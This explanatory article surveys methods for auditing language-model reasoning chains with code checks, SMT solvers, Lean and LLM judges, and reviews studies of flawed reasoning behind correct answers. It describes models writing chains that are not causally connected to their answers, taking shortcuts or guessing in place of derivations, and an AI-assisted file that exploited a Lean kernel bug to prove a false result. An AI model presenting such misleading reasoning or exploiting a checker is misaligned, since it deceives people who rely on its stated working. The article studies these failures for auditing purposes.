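# Auditing the reasoning chains of language models with executable code and formal solvers

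## What a reasoning chain is and what an audit of it can show

A large language model often solves a multi-step problem better if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These written steps are called its reasoning chain, or chain of thought. Some models write a chain because the prompt asks them to think step by step, and others because their training rewarded it. The reader gets an answer along with what looks like the working behind it.

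An audit examines that working, because a model can reach a right answer by way of a wrong step. Suppose someone asks whether a courier with a 60 kg limit will take an order of three boxes at 12 kg each and two boxes at 7 kg each, and the model writes:

1. Three boxes at 12 kg weigh 36 kg.
2. Two boxes at 7 kg weigh 16 kg.
3. The order weighs 36 + 16 = 52 kg.
4. 52 kg is under the 60 kg limit, so the courier will take the order.

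The answer is right, since the order weighs 50 kg. Step 2 is false. Step 3 is *valid*, meaning its conclusion follows from its premises, but it is not *grounded*. A grounded step takes its premises from the question, the data, a source document or accepted common knowledge, and the 16 kg comes from none of these. A chain is flawed if at least one step is false, unsupported or invalid, whatever its final answer.

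This chain would get full marks if it were checked only against an answer key, but with a limit of 51 kg the same mistake would lead to rejecting an order that fits. People also use the steps themselves, and a clerk might copy the incorrect 52 kg onto the freight form. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for translating chains into logic, reports that users in biomedical and legal work consider the accuracy of the reasoning as important as that of the answer. People mostly ask a model questions because they do not know the answer, so there is often no answer key, and the steps are much of the evidence they have.

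### Three properties that all go by the name of faithfulness

Much of the research on auditing chains uses the word "faithful", but papers differ in what they mean by it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew a distinction that helps to sort out these meanings. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, they argued that researchers should evaluate separately whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They imagined a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations would come with the correct answers, even though the highlighting would misrepresent how the model decided. They concluded that human judgement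 of an explanation measures plausibility and has no place in a test of faithfulness. A reader's finding the courier chain convincing is therefore not evidence that the chain is faithful.

Some later papers use "faithfulness" for the quality of the steps themselves. *FACT-E* (2026) defines "intra-chain faithfulness" by the logical links between steps and the correctness of their content. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) uses "causality" for whether each step follows logically from the ones before it. Readers who compare papers by their headings could be misled, because this "causality" is unrelated to what caused the answer.

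Causal faithfulness, by contrast, means that the written chain is what led the model to its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) says that information in the prompt should reach the answer through the chain, without bypassing it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the property into four conditions. Each step must be causally relevant, so a step fails if the model would give the same answer with that step negated. The answer must depend on the reasoning and not on some ulterior factor. The chain must disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. Finally, the reasoning should be sound by the standards of logic or law. The paper is inconsistent about this last condition. It says soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason wrongly, but then treats all four conditions as jointly necessary.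 For an audit, it is better to leave soundness out of the definition, because a chain can accurately record bad reasoning.

Many researchers rely on this causal property without testing for it. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on reasoning chains, and it put 21.7% of them in categories where a central method or a safety argument depends on the chain reflecting the model's internal computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 fell into these categories. Yet Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that a chain can be fluent and internally consistent but have no causal connection to the answer.

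"Faithful" has another meaning when a checker translates a chain into logic. A formal translation is faithful if it means the same thing as the original sentence. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *FaithformBench* and apply it to false sentences too, so a faithful translation of a wrong step must be wrong in the same way.

The courier chain shows that a chain can have one of these properties without the others. If the model really did add 36 to its mistaken 16, compare 52 with 60 and answer on that basis, the chain is causally faithful but still flawed. If the chain were corrected to read 14 kg and 50 kg, every step would hold. But the corrected chain would not have produced the answer if the user had remarked that the courier would surely take the order and the model would have agreed whatever the sum came to.

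A step can be translated correctly or incorrectly regardless of whether it is true or contributed to the answer. If a translator renders the false step 2 as 2 × 7 = 16, the formula is faithful to the sentence and a checker will rightly reject it, whether or not the step affected the answer. If the translator writes 2 × 7 = 14 instead, the checker passes a claim that is not in the chain. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. In the opposite fault, which they call error induction, the translator turns a true step into a false formula, as when "two boxes at 7 kg weigh 14 kg" becomes 2 + 7 = 14.

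Several papers combine these meanings or choose between them. *RFEval* (2026) calls reasoning faithful only if it takes a consistent stance and causally influences the output. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives two definitions. The first compares the model's chain with the correct chain, which the paper acknowledges cannot distinguish step-by-step reasoning from an explanation made up afterwards. The second requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes a step and observes what happens to the answer. This tests whether the step affects the answer, which checking the arithmetic cannot do, but it does not test whether the arithmetic is right.

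### Four kinds of checker

The simplest way to check a step is a code check, in which a language model writes a short program for the step and a computer runs it against the data. For step 2, the program might read the packing list, add up the weights of the 7 kg boxes and compare the total with 16. The total is 14, so the step fails. Anyone can repeat the run and get the same result. However, the program tests only how the model that wrote it interpreted the step, and the scope of the test matters. A program that only checks whether 52 is less than 60 will correctly find that the comparison holds and pass step 4, but it will not detect that the 52 is wrong.

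An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver works on formulas instead of data. It looks for values that make a set of logical and arithmetical formulas all true at once, or establishes that no such values exist. Feng and colleagues use Z3, a well-known SMT solver from Microsoft, to classify each step by its relation to the premises the chain has already established. The step is *entailed* if it must be true whenever the premises are, and *contradicted* if it cannot be true when they are. Otherwise it is consistent with the premises but does not follow from them.

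A solver that only searches for satisfying values can also test whether premises entail a step. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, part of its guide to Z3, explains that a formula is valid, or true under every assignment of values, precisely when its negation is unsatisfiable. Premises Γ entail a step φ when "if Γ, then φ" is valid. The negation of that statement is "Γ and not φ", which describes a counterexample, a situation where the premises hold and the step fails. The auditor therefore gives the solver the premises and the negated step. If the solver shows that no values satisfy both, no counterexample exists and the step follows. A second query, using the premises and the original step, tests whether the step contradicts the premises.

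| Can Γ and not-φ both hold? | Can Γ and φ both hold? | Relation of the step to the premises |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Entailed |
| Yes | No | Contradicted |
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| No | No | The premises contradict each other |

In the courier example, the premises give a total weight of 3 × 12 + 2 × 7 = 50 kg. Adding "the total is more than 60 kg" makes them inconsistent, so they entail that the order is within the limit. Adding "the two small boxes weigh 16 kg" also makes them inconsistent, so they contradict step 2. The premises are compatible with both the claim that the courier will deliver tomorrow and its negation. The bottom row of the table is a hazard because contradictory premises entail everything. If an auditor gives the solver step 2 as a premise alongside the numbers in the question, any claim can be proved, including that the order weighs a tonne. VeriCoT avoids this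 by testing for contradiction first and keeping any contradicted step out of the set of established statements.

It is easy to confuse "contradicted" with "neither". Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with Charlie, born in 2005, and the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, which makes Charlie at most 18 in 2023. They write that the checker would report the false step "Charlie is at most 15" as inconsistent with that premise. Under their own definitions, the step is unsupported but not inconsistent, because an age of 15 satisfies both the premise and the step, while an age of 17 satisfies only the premise. To find a contradiction, the checker needs another premise that sets a minimum age above 15. The difference affects what the auditor does next, since a contradiction points to an error and a "neither" may point only to a missing premise.

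A proof assistant applies a stricter standard for what counts as a reason. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, usually by software. In Lean, a person or a model supplies the proof, often with the help of automated tactics that fill in routine steps. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the result. According to Lean's documentation, bugs in the tactics do not make the system unsound, because the kernel does nothing but check proofs and it checks everything the tactics produce. Proof assistants suit claims about infinitely many cases. A program can confirm for the first million values of *n* that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², but a Lean proof covers every *n*. To refute a claim in Lean, one proves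 its negation, for instance by giving values that make the premises true and the conclusion false.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's reasoning. It reads the chain without translating it into a formal language, so it can assess steps that are hard to formalize, such as a claim that a careful sender would insure the boxes. A process reward model is similar, but developers train it to score each step of a chain. Mittal and Arike trace the judge to 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's ratings of open-ended conversations correlated well with human preferences. For process reward models, they point to a dataset that Lightman and colleagues released the same year, with 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions. Neither kind of model proves its verdicts, and a judge may reward a chain for sounding plausible. Formal checkers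 still sometimes need a judge, because a solver can derive conclusions from a false premise, such as that the sky is purple. Feng and colleagues therefore added an LLM judge to check whether the premises are acceptable.

### Soundness, completeness and the reach of a guarantee

A checker is *sound* if every step it passes holds, and *complete* if it passes every step that holds. An unsound checker misses some flaws, and an incomplete one fails to pass some good steps, either by rejecting them, which is a false alarm, or by giving no verdict, which lowers its coverage. Papers differ on whether the terms describe passes or reported failures. Cornish and colleagues call their test of translation systems sound, meaning that a failure it reports is very likely real. Their test is incomplete because it can overlook other failures.

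No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, and provers often run out of time on statements they could in principle settle. Cornish and colleagues therefore record whether each formal statement was proved, refuted, or neither. Z3 can likewise return "unknown". An auditor who treats a missing proof as a refutation will raise false alarms about steps that are correct but hard to prove.

Soundness also depends on the software. In July 2026, Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the file, which Ramana Kumar had produced with AI assistance, exploited a missing check in the kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, calls this an implementation bug, not a hole in the underlying theory. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug let a malicious program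 obtain a proof of any theorem. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the file because of an unrelated bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels, one of which had a proof of its own consistency. Using several kernels makes an undetected error much less likely, though the consistency proof still assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent.

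These precautions matter more than usual in audits of reasoning chains because a model typically writes the Lean code. Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, accepts that Lean code is an important signal but asks readers to run some tests first if an AI wrote it.

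Even a perfect kernel, however, can establish only that a theorem has a valid proof. Lean's guide separates this from the question of what the theorem means. Feng and colleagues describe the same limit for VeriCoT, which can prove that the formal version of a chain follows from the formal premises but cannot guarantee that the premises or the original sentences are correct.

A formal proof can differ from the written one even when the theorem is translated correctly. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between finding some Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem and translating the written proof faithfully. They report that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the proof in the text. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but it is not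 evidence that the written argument is correct. The same problem can arise in the four-line example about boxes. Lean will accept a short proof that 3 × 12 + 2 × 7 is at most 60, and that proof will not contain the number 16. To catch the error, the auditor has to submit step 2 as the model wrote it.

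## How flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer, and how often

The mistake in the courier chain didn't change the answer because the 60 kg limit left room for it. Flawed chains can reach a right answer in several other ways. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such chains in the output of Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained on mathematics with a reward for right answers only. With four annotators, they sorted the faults in those of its solutions that reached the right answer into six types. The most common, with 34 of 131 cases, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0.

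### Routes to a right answer

A model may have the answer before it has any argument for it. In one of Mang and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find all pairs of functions *f* and *g* that satisfy a certain equation. The model tries two pairs, finds that neither works, and then proposes *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, which is correct but doesn't follow from anything earlier in the chain. Mang and colleagues call such a jump a miracle step. They suspect that the model often recalls the answer from its training data and writes a derivation to fit it. To test this, they had the model answer without writing any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. Blind guessing is unlikely to explain this, because many of the problems have open-ended answers such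 as formulas. The result is consistent with recall, but it shows only that the model could produce the answer without written reasoning, not that it relied on that answer in a given chain. A model can also pick up an answer from a hint in the prompt.

Other chains use a method that is wrong in general but works on the numbers at hand. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but the same trick wrongly turns 26/64 into 2/4. A less obvious version is to test a rule for *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and declare it true for every *n*. Another is to assume that a triangle is equilateral in a problem where the triangle with the largest area happens to be equilateral.

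Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, study a broader class of shortcuts they call solution hacking, in which the model searches, enumerates or guesses where the problem calls for a derivation. In physics, the typical hack is to recall or guess a formula instead of deriving it. Not every such shortcut makes a chain flawed. One of their examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimates that the primes lie near 200,162, tests nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so if the primality tests and the multiplication are right, the chain proves its answer. An auditor checking whether the steps hold should pass it, even if someone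 measuring the model's skill in number theory would not.

Errors can also cancel. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that, asked for 15% of 80, multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes 12. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the second error exactly undoes the first. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) gives a longer example, in which the model Mathstral-7B has to find a probability in a dice game for a problem from the AIME, a US mathematics competition. The model adds 1/9, 1/18 and 1/18 and gets 7/18, although the sum is 2/9. It then multiplies 7/18 by 1/27 and gets 7/54, which is the correct probability, although the product is 7/486. Such neat cancellation may suggest that the model got its answer some other way, but the text alone is not enough to tell.

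A model can more easily reach a correct answer by luck when it has only a few options to choose from. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways …*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same problems as open, multiple-choice and true/false questions, and trained students checked the reasoning by hand. One set consisted of 300 short stories in which people carry objects from room to room. When the correct answer was "false", GPT-4o chose it 97% of the time, but its reasoning was right in only 68% of cases. For example, if the football is in the bathroom and the question asks whether it is in the garden, a model that wrongly traces it to the hallway will still answer "false". A smaller model, Gemma 7B, got 99% of the "true" items right, with correct reasoning in 31%, but only 19% of the "false" items. It apparently answered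 "true" most of the time, regardless of the story.

In some chains the model makes a false step but does not use it to reach its answer. This happens at the end of the chain about *f* and *g*, where the model tries to show that no pair works except the one it proposed. In this problem *f*²(*n*) means *f*(*f*(*n*)), which equals *n* if *f*(*n*) = *n*, but the model treats it as *n*² and derives *n*² + 1 = *n* + 1. It writes that this is not true for all *n*, which would rule out its own answer, and then gives that answer as the only solution. Similarly, a chain for a programming problem might include the false claim that a list is sorted, while the code finds the largest element with a function that works on a list in any order.

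### Why rewarding only the answer reinforces flawed chains

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each training question, the model writes a group of chains, and a program compares each final answer with the key. Training then makes chains with above-average rewards more likely. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, set out the usual reward, which is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the weight of chain *i* in the update is its *advantage*:

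*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a group has eight chains. Two are sound, two are flawed but reach the right answer, and four reach a wrong answer. The mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the sound chains and the flawed chains with the right answer all have an advantage of +1. Training reinforces both kinds equally because the formula doesn't depend on the steps.

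Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to look for flaws. The model got more and more answers right, but the share of flawed chains stayed at around 30%. They think training should not penalize these chains from the start, because a model that cannot yet solve a problem properly can still learn from a lucky success. Their method lowers the reward for a flawed chain with a right answer from 1 to 0. In the group above, the mean reward then falls to −0.25, so the lucky chains keep a small positive advantage. Once a group has four sound chains, two lucky ones and two wrong ones, the mean is +0.25 and training starts to discourage the lucky ones. Mang and colleagues instead graded whole solutions against a rubric for each problem, which led to 71% fewer miracle steps than answer-only training.

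*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defends answer-only rewards. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain are correct, and reports that training improves this measure from an early stage, including on new questions. This is to be expected, because sound chains reach the right answer more often than flawed ones and so earn more reward over many questions. The finding is compatible with that of Ding and colleagues. For example, if training raises a model's share of right answers from 40% to 60%, and 30% of right answers come from flawed chains both before and after, then right answers with sound chains rise from 28% to 42% of all attempts. Those with flawed chains also rise, from 12% to 18%.

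Rewarding correct answers also does not ensure that the answer depends on the chain. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separately measures whether a third party can check a chain and whether the chain affects the answer. Adding the two measures to the reward improved both without lowering accuracy.

### What the measurements found

The MathOlympiadEval dataset in *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes 146 competition problems that ask for a definite answer, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards based only on the final answer. The answer was right in 117 cases. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning, and each label went through three rounds of review. They judged the reasoning sound for 58 of the 117 right answers (49.6%). The figure was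 28 of 52 for the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad and 0 of 13 for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A single logical gap or unjustified conclusion was enough to fail a solution, so one that relied on an unproved pattern would fail even if everything in it was true.

Newer models did much better under a more lenient standard. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the error was in an idea the model was only exploring or later repaired. Another seven had errors in side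 remarks, and seven had calculation slips that did not affect the answer.

The argument for the answer failed only in the other two. One question was how many values in a certain spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that the values come in identical pairs. The two it treated as identical are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just because it lacked support, whereas Guo and colleagues' annotators marked unjustified conclusions as failures. The labels are also uncertain, because the physicists and the language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in only 79% of cases, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions.

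Ren and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on olympiad-level problems and Humanity's Last Exam. The share of right answers that came from a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0%. Shortcuts were more common on harder problems, appearing in 2.2% of all solutions on textbook exercises and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

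A panel of LLM judges produced these labels. Ren and colleagues compared the panel with PhD-level experts on a sample of 300 solutions and found that it missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. They conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but with these error rates, that holds only if more than about 30% of solutions are shortcuts. Below that level, false alarms outnumber misses, so a true rate of 10% would be reported as about 21%. The panel's error rates must also vary between sets of solutions, since it flagged only 2.2% of the textbook solutions. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than the reported ones.

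The rates for small models look far worse. Advani tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on school mathematics, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. On average across these tasks, flawed reasoning accompanied 50% of Mistral's right answers, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's. Three LLM judges scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. The majority verdict became the step's score, and a chain counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. If the judges gave the courier chain 0 for step 2 and 1 for each other step, it would score 0.75 and count as flawed. With two more correct steps, the chain would score 0.83 and pass despite the same mistake.

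This score includes any errors the judges made, because it is based only on their verdicts. Advani reports substantial agreement between raters (a kappa of 0.657, where 1 is perfect agreement), but judges can agree and still be wrong. A comparison with Song and colleagues suggests that these judges were harsh. Both studies tested Llama 3 8B on problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Advani's judges found flaws behind 59% of the model's right answers. Song and colleagues used a multiple-choice version, on which the model chose the right option 67% of the time. Their student judges accepted 81% of its chains, even though they required every step to be correct. Even if every chain they rejected had led to the right option, less than 29% of the right answers would have been flawed. Differences in the prompts and the selection of problems probably do not explain such a large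 gap.

Deng's audit found the highest rate of faulty reasoning behind right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 graded 239 AIME solutions with right answers, and 231 of them (96.7%) depended on faulty reasoning. The two judges agreed on 228 solutions, and Deng settled the rest with another run of Claude and a manual review. But these solutions were rare successes by weak models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, that made 4,096 attempts at each problem, and the problems were mostly beyond them. Deng included only problems that one model solved at least once and another never did. On the dice problem, Mathstral-7B gave the right answer in 6 of its 4,096 attempts, each time with wrong reasoning. Picking numbers from 0 to 999 at random would give the right answer about four times in as many attempts.

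There is less evidence on programming. *Are They All Good?* (2025), an analysis of 210 pairs of chains and programs, found errors in the chain for 11.9% of correct programs, and errors in 18.5% of the programs that had a correct chain. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts judged the reasoning incorrect in 160 of 230 cases on one coding benchmark and in 90 of 111 on another. These higher figures include programs that failed, so they do not show how often correct code comes with faulty reasoning.

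### Evidence that answer-only training can produce sound chains

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on artificial logic puzzles and rewarded only the final answer. Each puzzle gives facts and rules, such as "Alice has fur" and "If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and asks which of four statements follows. They then examined 1,768 chains with right answers. A program extracted simple claims about who has which property, and a theorem prover tested whether the puzzle entailed them. The puzzle entailed 94.6% of the roughly 89,000 claims. In 89.4% of the chains, the earlier claims entailed the answer. The other 10.6% is an upper limit on unsupported answers, because the test can also reject valid arguments that work by elimination or skip steps.

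This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason properly without any reward for its steps. But the puzzles also rule out several ways of getting the right answer by luck. They use invented words, so the model has no answers to recall, and each wrong option has a proof that fails at just one randomly chosen fact or rule, so superficial clues help little. The 94.6% is also the share of claims that were entailed, not the share of chains without errors. The average chain contained 50.5 claims, nearly three of which were not entailed. If one bad step makes a chain flawed, many of these chains are flawed, perhaps most of them unless the errors were concentrated in a few. The prover also tested whether each claim followed from the puzzle, not from the steps before it, so a lucky guess along the way would pass.

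### Why the rates differ

| Study | Models and task | Who labelled | What counted | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, competition mathematics | Graduate students | Any error or gap | 50.4% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three 2026 models, hard physics | Physicists, language models and lead author | Any false step | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Same solutions | Lead author's team | Failure of the main argument | 1.3% |
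| Ren and colleagues | Eleven models, hard science and mathematics | LLM judges, compared with experts | Shortcut in place of a derivation | 8.2–44.1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Three models, mathematics | One LLM judge | Unreliable reasoning | 20–40% |
| Advani | Three small models, mixed tasks | Three LLM judges | Average step score below 0.8 | 50–69% |
| Deng | Small models, rare AIME successes | Two LLM judges, some manual review | Error that the answer depends on | 96.7% |
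| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, logic puzzles | Theorem prover | Earlier claims do not entail the answer | At most 10.6% |

The definition of a flaw can greatly change the rate for the same solutions, as the two rows for Yeadon and colleagues show. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) found a similar effect when a panel of language models graded AIME 2026 solutions by the model nemotron-3-super. Solutions with a correct answer had an average of 0.99 defects, of which the panel considered 0.17 fatal.

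How often flawed reasoning leads to a right answer also depends on the model. Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems where their small model had reached every right answer through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose these 32 for being prone to lucky answers.

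Some published figures do not specifically measure flawed reasoning behind right answers. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* reports a mismatch between answer and reasoning in 38% of 480 evaluations on visual puzzles, but that figure also counts wrong answers with a sound understanding of the puzzle.

An auditor therefore cannot use a single rate to judge how far to trust right answers in general. An auditor who needs a rate for a particular task should have qualified people label a random sample of right answers from that task, using a written rule for what counts as a flaw.

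## Having the model write its reasoning in a form a program can check

An auditor must first choose whether to accept free prose or require the model to write its reasoning in a fixed form. With free prose, software has to extract the claims afterwards. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a finished chain as steps of a few set types, each with named premises. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract formal claims from explanations of program code, then used a logic program to test whether the claims supported the answer. The test caught six of eight wrong judgements about whether two programs were equivalent, but it did not check whether the claims were true of the code.

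The prose route works on any chain, including chains that nobody planned to audit. But it puts a translator between the chain and the check, and the translator can silently correct a mistake. The alternative is to require a record, in which the model names each step and states its inputs and outputs. A record of the courier chain might look like this:

| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| weigh | 3 boxes, 12 kg each | 36 kg |
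| weigh | 2 boxes, 7 kg each | 16 kg |
| add | 36 kg, 16 kg | 52 kg |
| compare | 52 kg, limit of 60 kg | within the limit |

A program can read these fields without interpreting a sentence. It can recompute 2 × 7 and find 14, confirm that the third step takes its inputs from the first two, and count the weighing steps to see whether the model left out a kind of box.

### Semi-structured reasoning models

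In *Watch Your Steps*, Cohen and Cohen (2024) developed a reasoning format that looks like the printout of a running Python program. Each step names a function, its inputs and the value it returns. To decide whether "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is plausible, the model writes that `sport_for('Santi Cazorla')` returned "soccer" and that `sport_for('scored a touchdown')` returned "NFL football and rugby". It then passes both values to `consistent_sports`, which returns "False". The model writes every output itself without running a program, so the format can cover steps that ordinary code could not carry out, but the outputs can be wrong.

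The format helps locate mistakes. If the first step returned "rugby", the error would be in that step. If it returned "soccer" but the third step listed "rugby" as its input, the model would have miscopied a value, which a program could detect by comparing two strings. Cohen and Cohen checked the chains with wrong answers by hand and found no clearly wrong step output in 22% of them. The fault in those chains was in how the steps fitted together.

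Cohen and Cohen got models to use the format by putting examples in the prompt. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model to use it by default and called the result a semi-structured reasoning model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on records written by Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, then applied reinforcement learning with one reward for a right answer and another for keeping to the format. Neither reward depends on whether the steps are correct, so this training can reinforce flawed chains, as answer-only training does.

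The main test was a set of medical calculations. The model reads a patient's notes and works out a score from a formula or a list of rules, such as adding a point if the heart rate is above 90. Leng and colleagues compared two kinds of audit on the resulting records.

In a *structured audit*, a person writes a query that every good record for the task should satisfy. One query counts the rules the model listed and the rules it evaluated. On the rule-based problems, 14% of records failed this query, and 21% of those had the right answer, compared with 47% of those that passed. The most common failure was adding up the points incorrectly, which happened in 20% of records. About a quarter of the records with this mistake still had the right answer, and they made up roughly one in eight of all the model's right answers. Checking only the final answers against an answer key would have missed the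 mistake in these records.

Passing a structured audit is weaker evidence. Even among records with a correct sum, fewer than half had the right answer, because most of these queries check how the steps fit together, not whether each output is true. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a related model that Leng and colleagues prompted to use the format, followed the procedure but carried out the individual steps badly. On the rule-based problems, it failed each query less than 5% of the time but got only 31% of the answers right.

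Some failures are also harmless. On the formula problems, 49% of records failed a query that recomputed the arithmetic, yet their answers were right about as often as those in the other records. The query required exact equality, whereas the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance.

A *typicality audit* needs no handwritten queries. It reduces each record to the order of its step names, and a statistical model estimates how common that order is for the task. The most typical third of records pass, the least typical third fail, and the middle third get no verdict. On formula problems, one version of this audit separated a group with 97% correct answers from a group with 72%. But an unusual order can still be correct. For Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the rule-based problems, Leng and colleagues found that typical records were right less often than unusual ones, although the difference was not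 statistically significant.

Semi-structured reasoning was about as accurate overall as prose. Leng and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to reason in prose, using the same two training stages. Across ten benchmarks, the semi-structured model averaged 59.9% and the prose model 59.1%. The semi-structured model did better on medical formulas (83.6% against 75.9%) and medical rules (43.2% against 38.4%), but scored about two points lower on a mathematics benchmark and four points lower on a set of graduate-level science questions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the format, because Claude wrote the semi-structured training examples for mathematics and medicine, while the prose model was trained on the datasets' own solutions. Among models without special training in the format, Cohen and Cohen found that most strong ones were about as accurate with it as without it,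 but many smaller ones were less accurate with it.

### VERA and the stale comment

The medical audits mostly compare parts of a record with each other. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) also compares the record with its source. Its system, VERA, audits the explanations models give when looking for memory and resource bugs in C and C++ code.

One such bug is a use-after-free. A program reserves some memory, uses it and then frees it for other purposes. If the program later goes back to that memory, it may crash or let an attacker take control. In Hu and colleagues' example, a function evicts an entry, `e`, from a cache:

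1. It calls `cache_remove`, which takes the entry's key out of an index but leaves the entry itself in memory. An outdated comment beside the call describes it as removing the entry.
2. It lowers `e->refs`, a count of how many users the entry still has.
3. If the count reaches zero, it frees the entry's name and then the entry.
4. It writes the entry's name to a log.

The bug is in step 4, because the name may no longer be there. The model relies on the comment, concludes that `cache_remove` frees the entry, and reports that step 2 uses freed memory. Its verdict, "vulnerable", is correct, but the bug the model describes does not exist. The comment also misled an LLM judge that read the explanation. A developer who trusted the explanation might move step 2 ahead of the call to `cache_remove` and leave the real bug in place.

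VERA requires the model to describe each piece of memory as null, allocated or freed, and certain operations move it from one state to another. A use-after-free is any access to memory in the freed state. The model writes its analysis in four blocks. The first lists the relevant pointers, their starting states and the operations on them. The second lists the possible paths through the code and traces each change of state. The third identifies the types of bug in the trace, and the fourth gives the verdict.

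For the cache function, the first block wrongly lists `cache_remove` as freeing `e` and omits the actual free in step 3 and the log call in step 4. The second block moves `e` to "freed" too early. The third reports a use-after-free, and the fourth concludes that the code is vulnerable.

VERA then checks for eight types of failure. Six of these checks use deterministic parsing, either alone or with a language model.

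| Failure type | Example | How VERA checks |
|---|---|---|
| Scope error | The record omits a pointer or lists an operation that is not in the code | Parsing |
| External assumption | The model infers from a comment that a function frees memory | Language model |
| State transition error | The state changes at the wrong operation or in the wrong order | Parsing |
| Alias error | Two pointers share memory, but the record marks only one as freed | Language model |
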